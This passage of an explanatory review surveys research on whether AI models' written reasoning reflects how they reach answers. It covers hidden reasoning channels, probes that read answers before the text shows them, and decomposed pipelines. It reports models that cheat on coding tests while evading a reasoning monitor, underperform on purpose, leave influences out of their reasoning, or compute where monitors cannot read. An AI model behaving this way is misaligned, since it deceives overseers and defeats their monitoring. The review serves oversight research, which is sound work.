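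In one example, the prompt asked for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. The left-to-right model Gemma 4 began with −1 and then worked out that the answer was −25. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then −25 as it filled in the reasoning below, so its finished text opened with the right answer. This is a single example chosen by the developer. It is the reverse of the insurer's example because the answer is printed first, although the model settled on it with the help of the reasoning.

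A diffusion model's finished text does not show whether the reasoning or the answer came first. To establish which reasoning was in place when the answer became final, a monitor needs either a log of when each token became permanent or proof that the decoder applied a rule such as frontier gating.

Even then, the log covers only the visible tokens, and the network may have computed the answer internally much earlier. In LLaDA, a prediction is discarded when the software masks it again, and the next step starts from the tokens on the canvas. DiffusionGemma also feeds its previous predictions back into the network at each step, so even if a gate kept "pay" off the canvas until the reasoning was complete, an early prediction of "pay" could still influence that reasoning.

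## A separate reasoning channel before the visible answer

Most models in use today write from left to right and normally reason in a separate channel before they answer. In Lee and colleagues' tests, such a channel recovered most of the accuracy lost to strict output formats. However, providers show developers little of this reasoning, and a model can sometimes skip it.

### How training fills the channel

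Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models such as DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, to reason inside the channel's markers. The training program has the model answer each question several times, grades the final answers, and adjusts the network to make the better responses more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each response with the others to the same question:

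A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for response i, and A_i is how strongly training favours it. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives each right response a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response, including the reasoning tokens, gets that response's score. The model therefore learns to write reasoning that tends to end in right answers, even though nobody grades the reasoning.

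In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Rewarding right answers encourages relevant, well-supported reasoning because it helps the model. It does not encourage brevity or clarity, and the model is not penalized for continuing to deliberate in writing after its answer has settled. They acknowledge that DeepSeek's actual reward was more complicated.

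### Who can read the channel

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning. With a closed model, an application's developer gets a summary at most, and users see only what the developer shows them. The table draws on the companies' own documentation, Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
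| Full reasoning text | Never available | Never available | Never available |
| Summary | On request for the newest models | On request | On request |
| Can visible text come before the reasoning? | Only if the model skips its initial thinking | Yes | The guide does not rule it out |
| Who pays for the hidden tokens? | The developer | The developer | The developer |

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return summaries. A different model writes these summaries, so a developer who reads one depends on that model to include what matters. Providers also return encrypted data that lets the model continue its reasoning later, but developers cannot read it. So only the provider of a closed model can check the full reasoning text, and OpenAI lists monitoring it among its safeguards, both in training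 and after release.

A separate channel also does not guarantee that the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic does not let developers turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, but these models can skip it when a request seems simple. OpenAI's guide, written for GPT-5.5, describes models that can write visible text before thinking and between stretches of thinking. It suggests a short opening message for applications whose users would otherwise wait too long. If the insurer's program treated the first visible text as the recommendation, it might record a verdict that the model wrote before reasoning. OpenAI provides a label that separates such commentary from the final answer.

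The insurer can at least check whether any reasoning took place. Anthropic returns an empty thinking block when it withholds the text, and OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens. But the insurer cannot replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer to see whether the recommendation changes, because Anthropic and Google require developers to send reasoning blocks back unchanged.

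Hidden reasoning can also carry an early conclusion into a later turn. Current Claude models keep their thinking from previous turns in the context by default. If the insurer sent the claim form and the estimate first and the plumber's report in a second message, the model might read the report with the conclusion "pay" already in its context from its earlier hidden reasoning.

### When the answer becomes readable

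Boppana and colleagues had full access to the text and activations of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions often take several steps.

The researchers tried to predict each model's final answer from progressively longer portions of its reasoning, using a probe, forced answering and a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose. If the text did not yet favour an option, it was to answer "N/A".

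An ordinary probe that read one token's activations predicted 32% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux, barely better than chance. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in the text so far. It averaged 88% accuracy across all positions.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the very start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. They measured this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose. A value near zero means that the monitor's accuracy rose about as fast as the other method's:

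| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for gpt-oss-120b. The measure also does not capture a constant gap, so it would be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, even though the text would always lag behind the activations. Even on about 60% of GPQA-Diamond questions, the probe, the forced answer or both matched DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the start, though sometimes by luck.

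Part of the monitor's delay came from its instructions, which told it not to solve the question itself and to choose "N/A" when in doubt. But that caution can't explain the delay in one example, where DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had put more than 90% probability on its eventual answer since before the first word.

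Larger models reached this state sooner. Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In the smallest, the probe's accuracy started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model can therefore need written reasoning for a question that a large model can answer with very little.

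### Backtracking and changes of answer

DeepSeek-R1 also produced reasoning that changed its answer. On a question about printing an item in Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another option.

To test whether such moments usually reflect a real change, the researchers had Gemini label every step in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They then compared responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout with the rest. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses, the confident responses contained 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

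The summary of *Reasoning Theater* overstates this result by saying that these moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe, when their rate in other responses is about half as high. The moments also did not reliably coincide with the shifts. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the length of the window. A "wait" in the text is some evidence of real uncertainty, but, as Scalena and colleagues also found, it does not indicate when the answer settled.

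### Stopping when the probe is confident

Like Datta and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues used a probe to stop the reasoning early, but they took the answer from the probe itself. On MMLU-Redux, stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. They summarize the savings at similar accuracy as up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.

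These savings are larger than the 38% that Datta and colleagues' probe achieved on multiple-choice questions with a small loss, but the models and questions differ. Taking the answer from the probe requires a short list of possible answers. Stopping early could also leave a supervisor with less to read. On easy questions, the probe is often confident before the text favours any option, so the insurer might get a recommendation with reasoning that stops before reaching it.

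### The case for reading the channel

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations described the chance to monitor a model's reasoning as new and fragile. They argued that models often have to write out their working on hard problems, even if they write unfaithful reasoning on easy ones. Someone reading the reasoning can also notice problems that nobody thought to train a probe for.

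Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, recount that Baker and colleagues' monitors, which read frontier models' reasoning, reliably caught the models cheating on coding tasks. Attempts to catch models that underperform on purpose had mixed results.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested the argument on a puzzle that models cannot solve without written steps. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model tracks them through a series of swaps, writing out the full arrangement each time. Suppose the boxes start as A, B, C, D. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B, A, C, D. Xin replaces this line with a wrong arrangement, such as C, A, B, D, and lets the model continue. If the next swap exchanges boxes 2 and 4, a model that relies on the written line ends with C, D, B, A, while one that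 tracks the letters internally could still reach the correct result, B, D, C, A.

These results are for the post-trained versions of Qwen3. Guessing would be right 4.2% of the time.

| Parameters | Followed the altered line | Right without written steps, two swaps | Right without written steps, four or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.8% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.4% | 23.3% | 5.0% |
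| 4 billion | 91.3% | 46.3% | 4.8% |
| 8 billion | 94.1% | 44.7% | 5.1% |
| 14 billion | 99.6% | 58.3% | 3.9% |

Larger models handled two swaps internally more often, but none could manage four. They also relied more on the written steps, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models often relied on them less. These results are compatible because most of the questions in that earlier study did not require written work. Ability explains part of the increase in reliance, since a model that can't track the letters can't follow an altered line either. But among the 12 more capable models from three families, reliance still rose with size when Xin counted only problems that the model had tracked correctly up to the altered step.

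This is strong evidence that the text determines the answer in this puzzle. But Xin switched off the models' reasoning channel and used examples to show them what to write at each step. In ordinary use, no such examples dictate what a model writes in the channel. The models also almost never caught the error, since they followed the altered line almost every time. A model whose reasoning is easy to monitor can therefore still be misled easily by errors in that reasoning.

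### Influences that never reach the text

A task may require written reasoning without requiring the model to write down everything that influences it. Bürger and colleagues illustrate this with a medical case in which the model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units before it can diagnose the patient. It needs the text for the conversion but could take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. They distinguish four levels:

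| Level | What requires written reasoning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing, because the model may be able to answer without it |
| 1 | Reaching the answer |
| 2 | Taking the particular influence into account |
| 3 | Taking the influence into account over a run of steps devoted mainly to it |

To measure how often the text leaves out an influence, they removed one fact from the prompt and compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis. Let p₁ be that rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. The share of correct answers that must have depended on the fact is at least

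R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the model is right in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without it, R is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5, or 20%. Bürger and colleagues divide the share of correct responses whose reasoning uses the fact by R and cap the score at 1. If 2% of correct responses use the fact, the score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. To ensure that the reasoning is necessary, they count only cases in which the model has less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning.

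In one test, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never cited either as grounds for the answer. Repeating a fact didn't count as citing it, because the model often restated the whole patient record before starting. Another language model labelled the reasoning, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 93% to 95% of cases.

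They next looked for where these facts had their effect. They took reasoning the model had written without the fact, cut it off where the forced answer stopped changing, and added the fact to the prompt without changing the reasoning. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, although the text did not mention it. The result resembles Macar and colleagues' finding that a hint can bias many small steps without appearing in any of them.

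Rationalization cannot explain these omissions, since the model could not have reached the answer before reasoning. But Bürger and colleagues tested only harmless influences, in models with up to 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score on their test by calling every fact influential. They expect monitoring to work better at the highest level, where the model has to reason about the influence itself over many steps.

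If the model cited the months of corrosion as a reason to refuse, the insurer would have some evidence that it used the plumber's report. The absence of the manager's note from the reasoning is much weaker evidence that the note had no effect. The insurer could test the note's effect directly by removing it and running the claim again several times.

### Training pressure on the text

Developers pay for every reasoning token, so they have an incentive to train models to write less. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-120b for short reasoning that still led to right answers, and had another model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and for legibility. After 200 training steps, the geometric mean of the two ratings fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems. These are moderate losses, and the ratings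 do not measure how many problems a monitor would have missed.

Training against a monitor did far more damage. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass the programming tests it could see while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. Of the resulting model's solutions, 86% were cheats, meaning they passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheats.

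They then tried to repair both models with a reward for reasoning that makes the output more predictable. For output o_i, written after reasoning z_i in response to prompt x, the reward is

r_i = (1 / |o_i|) · [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))].

Here π is the model's probability, |o_i| is the output's length in tokens, and z_1 to z_n are the pieces of reasoning that the model wrote in n attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the output is the single token "refuse". If its probability is 90% after the reasoning that preceded it and averages 45% over all n pieces of reasoning, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If "refuse" is equally likely after every piece of reasoning, the reward is zero. A second term limits how far training can change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning, to keep the model from developing a private code.

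| Programming model | Cheated | Solved correctly | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With both terms, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheats, but the model cheated much less, so undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all solutions to roughly 17%. In the model with shortened reasoning, the same method restored 56% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings.

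This reward links the reasoning to the answer, which helps a monitor, but it would not make a model weigh the evidence before committing to an answer. If the insurer's model began its reasoning with "I will recommend payment" and then recommended payment, the output would be highly predictable from the reasoning text.

Developers can also put training pressure on the reasoning text by mistake. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitoring. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

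### Reasoning outside the text

Language models can do computation that does not show in the text they write. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models that had to answer immediately, with and without a fixed filler sequence before the answer, such as a list of animals. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them, yet it raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers. It also enabled Claude Opus 4.5 to satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without becoming less accurate at its main task.

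The filler gave the model more tokens to compute over, but this may not explain all of the gain. In one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, the benefit remained even when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from drawing on the question, so it must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributed its attention. Filler also helped much less than ordinary written reasoning, and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that it would hide misbehaviour in realistic use.

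Developers can also build or train models to do more of their reasoning internally. Baherwani and colleagues describe one method that gradually removes written steps during training, and another that uses the network's final activations, instead of a token, as its next input. Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a related technique called recurrent depth, in which the network passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token.

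OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitors did worse than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when they could see the full context. This comparison cannot show how much of the decline came from recurrent depth, because the two models probably also differ in their training. If the insurer moved to a model like this, the reasoning could still appear before the recommendation, while more of the work behind the recommendation happened where even the provider's monitors could not read it.

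## Subquestions answered in separate calls

An early answer can reach a separate call only if the program copies it there as text. Research on whether this isolation makes written reasoning more faithful goes back to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023).

### Three ways to work through a question

The researchers compared three procedures on a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. One question they gave the model was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

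In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step, and a follow-up message then prompts it for the most likely answer. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model also works in a single context, but it writes its reasoning as subquestions with answers. For example, it writes a subquestion about when The Shins formed and answers 1996, writes another about when Paramore formed and answers 2004, and then chooses "yes".

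Factored decomposition uses separate calls:

1. One call reads the question and writes a list of subquestions. Each has to make sense to someone who has never seen the original question. It can contain a blank for an earlier answer, as in "Who is the wife of ____?"
2. The program sends every subquestion without a blank to a fresh call, which sees nothing else of the problem.
3. The model that wrote the list receives the answers, fills in the blanks and revises the remaining subquestions. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until it signals that it has enough information.
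4. A last call reads the original question again, together with all the subquestions and their answers, and picks an option.

In the insurer's system, a fresh call could contain the plumber's report and the question of how long the joint had been leaking, but not the note that a manager expects the claim to be paid. But the calls in steps 1 and 4 contain the whole file, so the note could still affect their outputs. Step 1 might not produce a question about the leak, and step 4 might not use the answer.

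### Less bias and lower accuracy

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. To find out whether the model used its reasoning, they planted mistakes in it, as Lanham and colleagues had, and checked whether the final answer changed. They also biased the prompt, in one test by having the user suggest a wrong answer and in the other by making option A the right answer to every worked example.

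| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example had answer A (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept about a third of the accuracy that chain of thought added.

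Separate calls made the most difference when the user suggested an answer. Writing subquestions in a single context gave no protection, so the benefit must have come from the isolation. With planted mistakes, most of the increase came from having the model write its reasoning as questions and answers, and isolation added only 5 points.

Even those 5 points are uncertain. In the last call of factored decomposition, the model was instructed that the subanswers were accurate and that it should defer to them on all matters. The other two procedures had no such instruction. A model that defers as instructed will follow a planted mistake more often, whether or not the calls are separate.

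In a further test, users introduced themselves with their opinions before asking a question on a related topic. An unbiased model would disagree with the user in about half of cases. The model disagreed in about 5% with either single-context procedure and in 14.7% with factored decomposition, but the improvement probably isn't a success for isolation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute it mainly to badly phrased subquestions, which left the fresh calls without the information they needed to infer the user's views, and they don't count it as a gain in faithfulness. Elsewhere, the model also wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, and it sometimes asked them again.

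### Stronger models gain less

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, without documents or search, on 1,433 factual questions that each required several facts. For example, to name the founding member of the European Union with the northernmost capital, a model has to list the founders, find their capitals and compare them. The researchers prepared the subquestions in advance and checked them by hand, so poor subquestions could not have caused the errors.

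The models answered directly, answered all the subquestions in one call, or answered each in an isolated call without the original question. These are simple averages over the six question sets for the five largest models:

| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Change with subquestions in one call (points) | Change with isolated calls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
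| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The two open-weight models gained about as much from subquestions in one call as from isolated calls. Their direct answers included no written steps, so the gains may have come more from writing out steps than from isolation. GPT-5.1, which already reasons before answering, gained almost nothing from the list of subquestions and lost nearly 4 points when it answered them in isolation. The last three models date from 2025, and these results don't suggest that stronger models would benefit more.

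Madhwal and colleagues found that separate calls can also help detect errors. When the direct answer and the decomposed answer disagreed, the direct answer was often wrong, and disagreement detected errors better than the standard uncertainty measures they tried. The insurer could process each claim both ways and send it to a person when the answers disagree, though this would miss cases where both methods make the same error.

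### Why a message cannot beat the full context

There is a theoretical reason to expect a loss, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, take from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the message that one call passes to the next. Since M is produced from C alone, it cannot contain any information about Y that C lacks:

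I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A perfect reader of C does at least as well as a perfect reader of M, because it could write M from C and continue from there.

Language models are imperfect readers, so a short message can help the next call by making a fact easier to find or saving it some work. The inequality does not account for these benefits or for the reason to isolate a call. Hiding the manager's note could never help a perfect reader, which would give the note exactly the weight it deserves, but it helps a model that would otherwise give the note too much weight.

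Tran and Kiela compared a single call with a pipeline of several calls, giving both the same total budget of reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single call averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of multi-step questions, and the pipeline averaged 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were 42.6% and 38.7%. The pipeline did better with only 100 tokens, mostly because of two Gemini models whose reasoning budgets the researchers could control only approximately. It also did better when the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones. Separate calls may therefore help when the input is very corrupted, but a set of four readable documents is not.

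### How a relation gets lost

*Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) uses a word problem that shows the information a message can lose. An apple costs $2, and a pear costs one and a half times as much. What do two apples and two pears cost? A pear costs $3, so the answer is $10.

Suppose a pipeline of four calls works on this problem, and each call after the first reads only the previous call's output. In this invented run, the first call lists the numbers in one version and also keeps the relation between the prices in the other:

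| Call | Task | Output if the relation is dropped | Output if the relation is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List what matters | Apple: $2. Pear: 1.5. Buy 2 of each. Total cost? | Apple: $2. Pear: 1.5 × apple price. Buy 2 of each. Total cost? |
| 2 | Write the expression | 2 × 2 + 2 × 1.5 | 2 × 2 + 2 × (1.5 × 2) |
| 3 | Calculate | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | State the answer | $7 | $10 |

In the first version, the answer is wrong even though every number is correct and every later call works as intended. A supervisor who checked the third call would find no arithmetic errors. Finding the mistake requires comparing the first call's list with the original problem.

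### Measuring the loss between calls

Bu and colleagues measured how much accuracy pipelines lose in this way. They ran each pipeline in two versions with the same model, calls, instructions and limit on output length. In the strict version, each later call sees only the previous call's output. In the full version, it also sees the original problem. They define the decomposition tax as

tax = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict).

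They tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, using 200 problems each from MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with awkward numbers. Their main pipeline had four calls, and the first had to list the quantities and the question. A single call that reasoned step by step served as a reference. The table shows the model with the largest tax and the three newest models, all on MATH-500:

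| Model | Strict pipeline | Full pipeline | Single call | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% | 40.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 22.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 10.0 |

Of the 20 models compared on this pipeline, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Showing the problem to every call still left the pipeline worse than a single call. When a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, this full version typically recovered 63% of the difference.

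The full version gives each call a longer prompt, and length alone might have helped. Bu and colleagues tested this with a placebo on GSM-Hard, using three models. They showed the problem again but replaced all its words, except at most one, with blanks. This added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point. So the missing content, rather than the shorter prompt, explains the loss on GSM-Hard. They did not run a placebo on MATH-500, where the losses were largest, or test how the strict pipeline would perform with extra tokens for its own reasoning.

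In the 2023 experiments, factored decomposition scored only 3.8 points lower than decomposition in one context, a much smaller loss than the strict pipeline's. Both the questions and the design were different. In the 2023 design, the call that wrote the subquestions and the last call always received the original question. In the strict pipeline, calls after the first receive neither the problem nor any earlier message except the latest, so the pipeline's loss includes the effect of missing both.

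### Keeping the relationships

Much of the tax depended on the instruction to a single call. In a three-call pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied what this call had to pass on and whether it wrote a list or prose. The table gives gemma-3-12B's tax on MATH-500, in points:

| What the call had to keep | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus "every relationship stated between them" | 4.5 | 7.0 |

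Adding those few words to the list instruction reduced the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Prose also did better than a list for seven of the nine models on MATH-500, possibly because a sentence needs a verb that connects the quantities.

Struppek and colleagues split each problem across two calls. The first is told to extract the facts, the question and any mathematical relations, and the second reasons from that extract alone. When Qwen3 32B did both steps, it solved 98.0% of MATH-500, down from 99.0% with a single call on the original problem, but used about 40% fewer tokens. On GSM-Hard, its score rose from 70.1% to 73.8%. These scores are lenient because a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right.

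The method failed with the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, whose score on MATH-500 dropped from 90.2% to 24.4% because it could rarely produce a usable extract. Even good extracts sometimes omitted a detail, such as an instruction to give the answer as a percentage. But with a capable model, a single handover that keeps the relations can reduce accuracy very little. The large losses in Bu and colleagues' experiments came from longer pipelines with narrower messages.

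Whether the insurer's exclusion applies depends on the order and duration of events, so the output of the call that processes the plumber's report should include the fact that the joint had dripped for months before the pipe burst.

### Where to show the problem again

A developer who can show the problem again to only one call might choose the earliest one, since everything later depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline in which the first call restated the problem fully, the second condensed it, and the third worked from the condensed message. They showed the problem again to either the second call or the third.

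Showing the original problem to the third call worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models on both sets of problems. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it to the third call raised accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 25 points from showing it to every call. Showing it to the second call lowered that model's accuracy by 2.5 points. It lowered accuracy for all seven models on MATH-500, but for only three on GSM-Hard. The second call already had a full restatement of the problem and was still instructed to condense, so seeing the original added little.

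The insurer's pipeline should therefore pass the plumber's report to the call that applies the policy. Giving the report again to the call that summarizes it would not help if that call still has to reduce it to one line.

### Predictions that failed

Several of the predictions that Bu and colleagues recorded in advance failed. The most important was a rule for finding the call that loses accuracy. They expected a condensed message to harm a call that could output only an expression, but not one that could reason step by step, since it could work out what was missing. They tested the rule on GSM-Hard with a new pipeline that sent the same kind of condensed list to both calls. On all four models, the call that could reason gained more from seeing the problem again, so step-by-step reasoning evidently does not recover a relation that the message has dropped. For gemma-3-12B, the call that could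 reason gained 46 points and the restricted one gained 9.

They also predicted that showing half of the problem's words would recover at least 30% of the loss. It recovered almost nothing on any of the three models, and showing three quarters recovered only 15% to 40%. This makes sense if a problem is unusable until the key relation is visible. They expected that when two calls followed the lossy message, the first would benefit more than the second from seeing the problem, but this was true for only two of seven models.

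The prediction that the tax would have the same causes in newer models also failed. For most older models on MATH-500, the wording of the message mattered more than whether the next call could reason. For gemma-4-12B, the wording made a difference of about 1 point, while letting the next call reason made a difference of about 14 points.

The study also changed its purpose. Bu and colleagues had originally registered a test of a program that would choose which calls to show the problem to. They never formally scored that plan's seven main predictions and withdrew them after the experiments had ended. One prediction was that pipelines whose messages preserve the problem would have no tax, but one such pipeline lost 34 points. They also worked out how to group their statistical tests while the experiments were running, and first wrote down the full grouping after they ended. These changes make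 the count of significant results less reliable, but a gap of 40 points is far too large to result from them.

It is less clear how far the results extend beyond mathematics. On the one other task that Bu and colleagues could measure properly, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, but these covered only two models.

### Seeing the problem again lets a call start over

Repeating the original problem in a later call supplies facts that an isolated call lacks, but the call is then no longer isolated. If the third call in the fruit example includes both the wrong expression and the original problem, the model might correct the expression. It might also ignore the expression and solve the problem from scratch, in which case the order of the earlier calls no longer matters.

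Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a result from Bu and colleagues suggests that calls do start over. In another pipeline, the last call only had to put the finished answer into the required format. Showing it the original problem raised accuracy on GSM-Hard by 14 points for two of the four models. Some of this could come from better formatting, but a gain that large probably means the call was changing answers.

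*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows an intermediate result when it can also see the original input. In each task, a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer. In one, the model fills in a checklist about a student's chemistry answer, and the grade is the sum of the points for each item. After the model had given a grade, the researchers edited its checklist and asked for the grade again, with the student's answer still in the prompt. A model that relies on the checklist should give the edited checklist's total.

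These are the results for Qwen3 32B with its reasoning channel turned off:

| Task | Intermediate result | Answer followed from the model's own version | Answer also followed from the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer | Checklist with points | 85% | 75% |
| Check a claim | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |
| Check a statement against a table | Database query | 57% | 47% |
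| Predict a program's output | Step-by-step trace | 66% | 24% |

The model followed the checklist best when it had to add up points, which is hard to do without a checklist. It followed the trace worst, probably because it could work out the program's output from the code. Greater ability sometimes made this worse. Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, fell from 74% to 16% on the same task.

Models generally followed checklist edits that corrected their own mistakes less often than edits that introduced errors. Ignoring a false edit that the original input contradicts could be sensible, but that doesn't explain why models ignored corrections. A claims handler who corrects a wrong entry in the model's notes therefore can't assume that the recommendation will change.

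Stronger instructions did not help reliably. Telling Qwen3 8B to treat the intermediate result as the most authoritative evidence raised the share of cases in which it followed both versions from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on the claims task. Somov and colleagues got better results by having the model pass its checklist to a small program that applied the rule. The gap between the two measures then fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. This improvement came partly because the model no longer had to do the calculation, and partly because it could no longer reach the answer by another route.

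The insurer could apply its exclusion this way. One call would determine whether the leak was gradual, another would determine whether the policy excludes gradual leaks, and ordinary code would refuse the claim if both answers were yes. The manager's note could not affect the code's step. But if the first call misread the plumber's report, the code would still use the wrong answer, whereas a model reading the whole file might have caught the mistake.

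Many decisions can't be reduced to such a rule, so a model has to take the last step, and it needs to see enough of the file to judge. The developer can still choose what to leave out of that call. For example, the call could include the four documents but not the manager's note, or leave out only a tentative answer. The log records what each call received, but not whether the last call used the subanswers. To test that, a supervisor has to change one of them, such as "months" to "hours", and run the last call again.

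## Evidence checked by a call that cannot see the tentative answer

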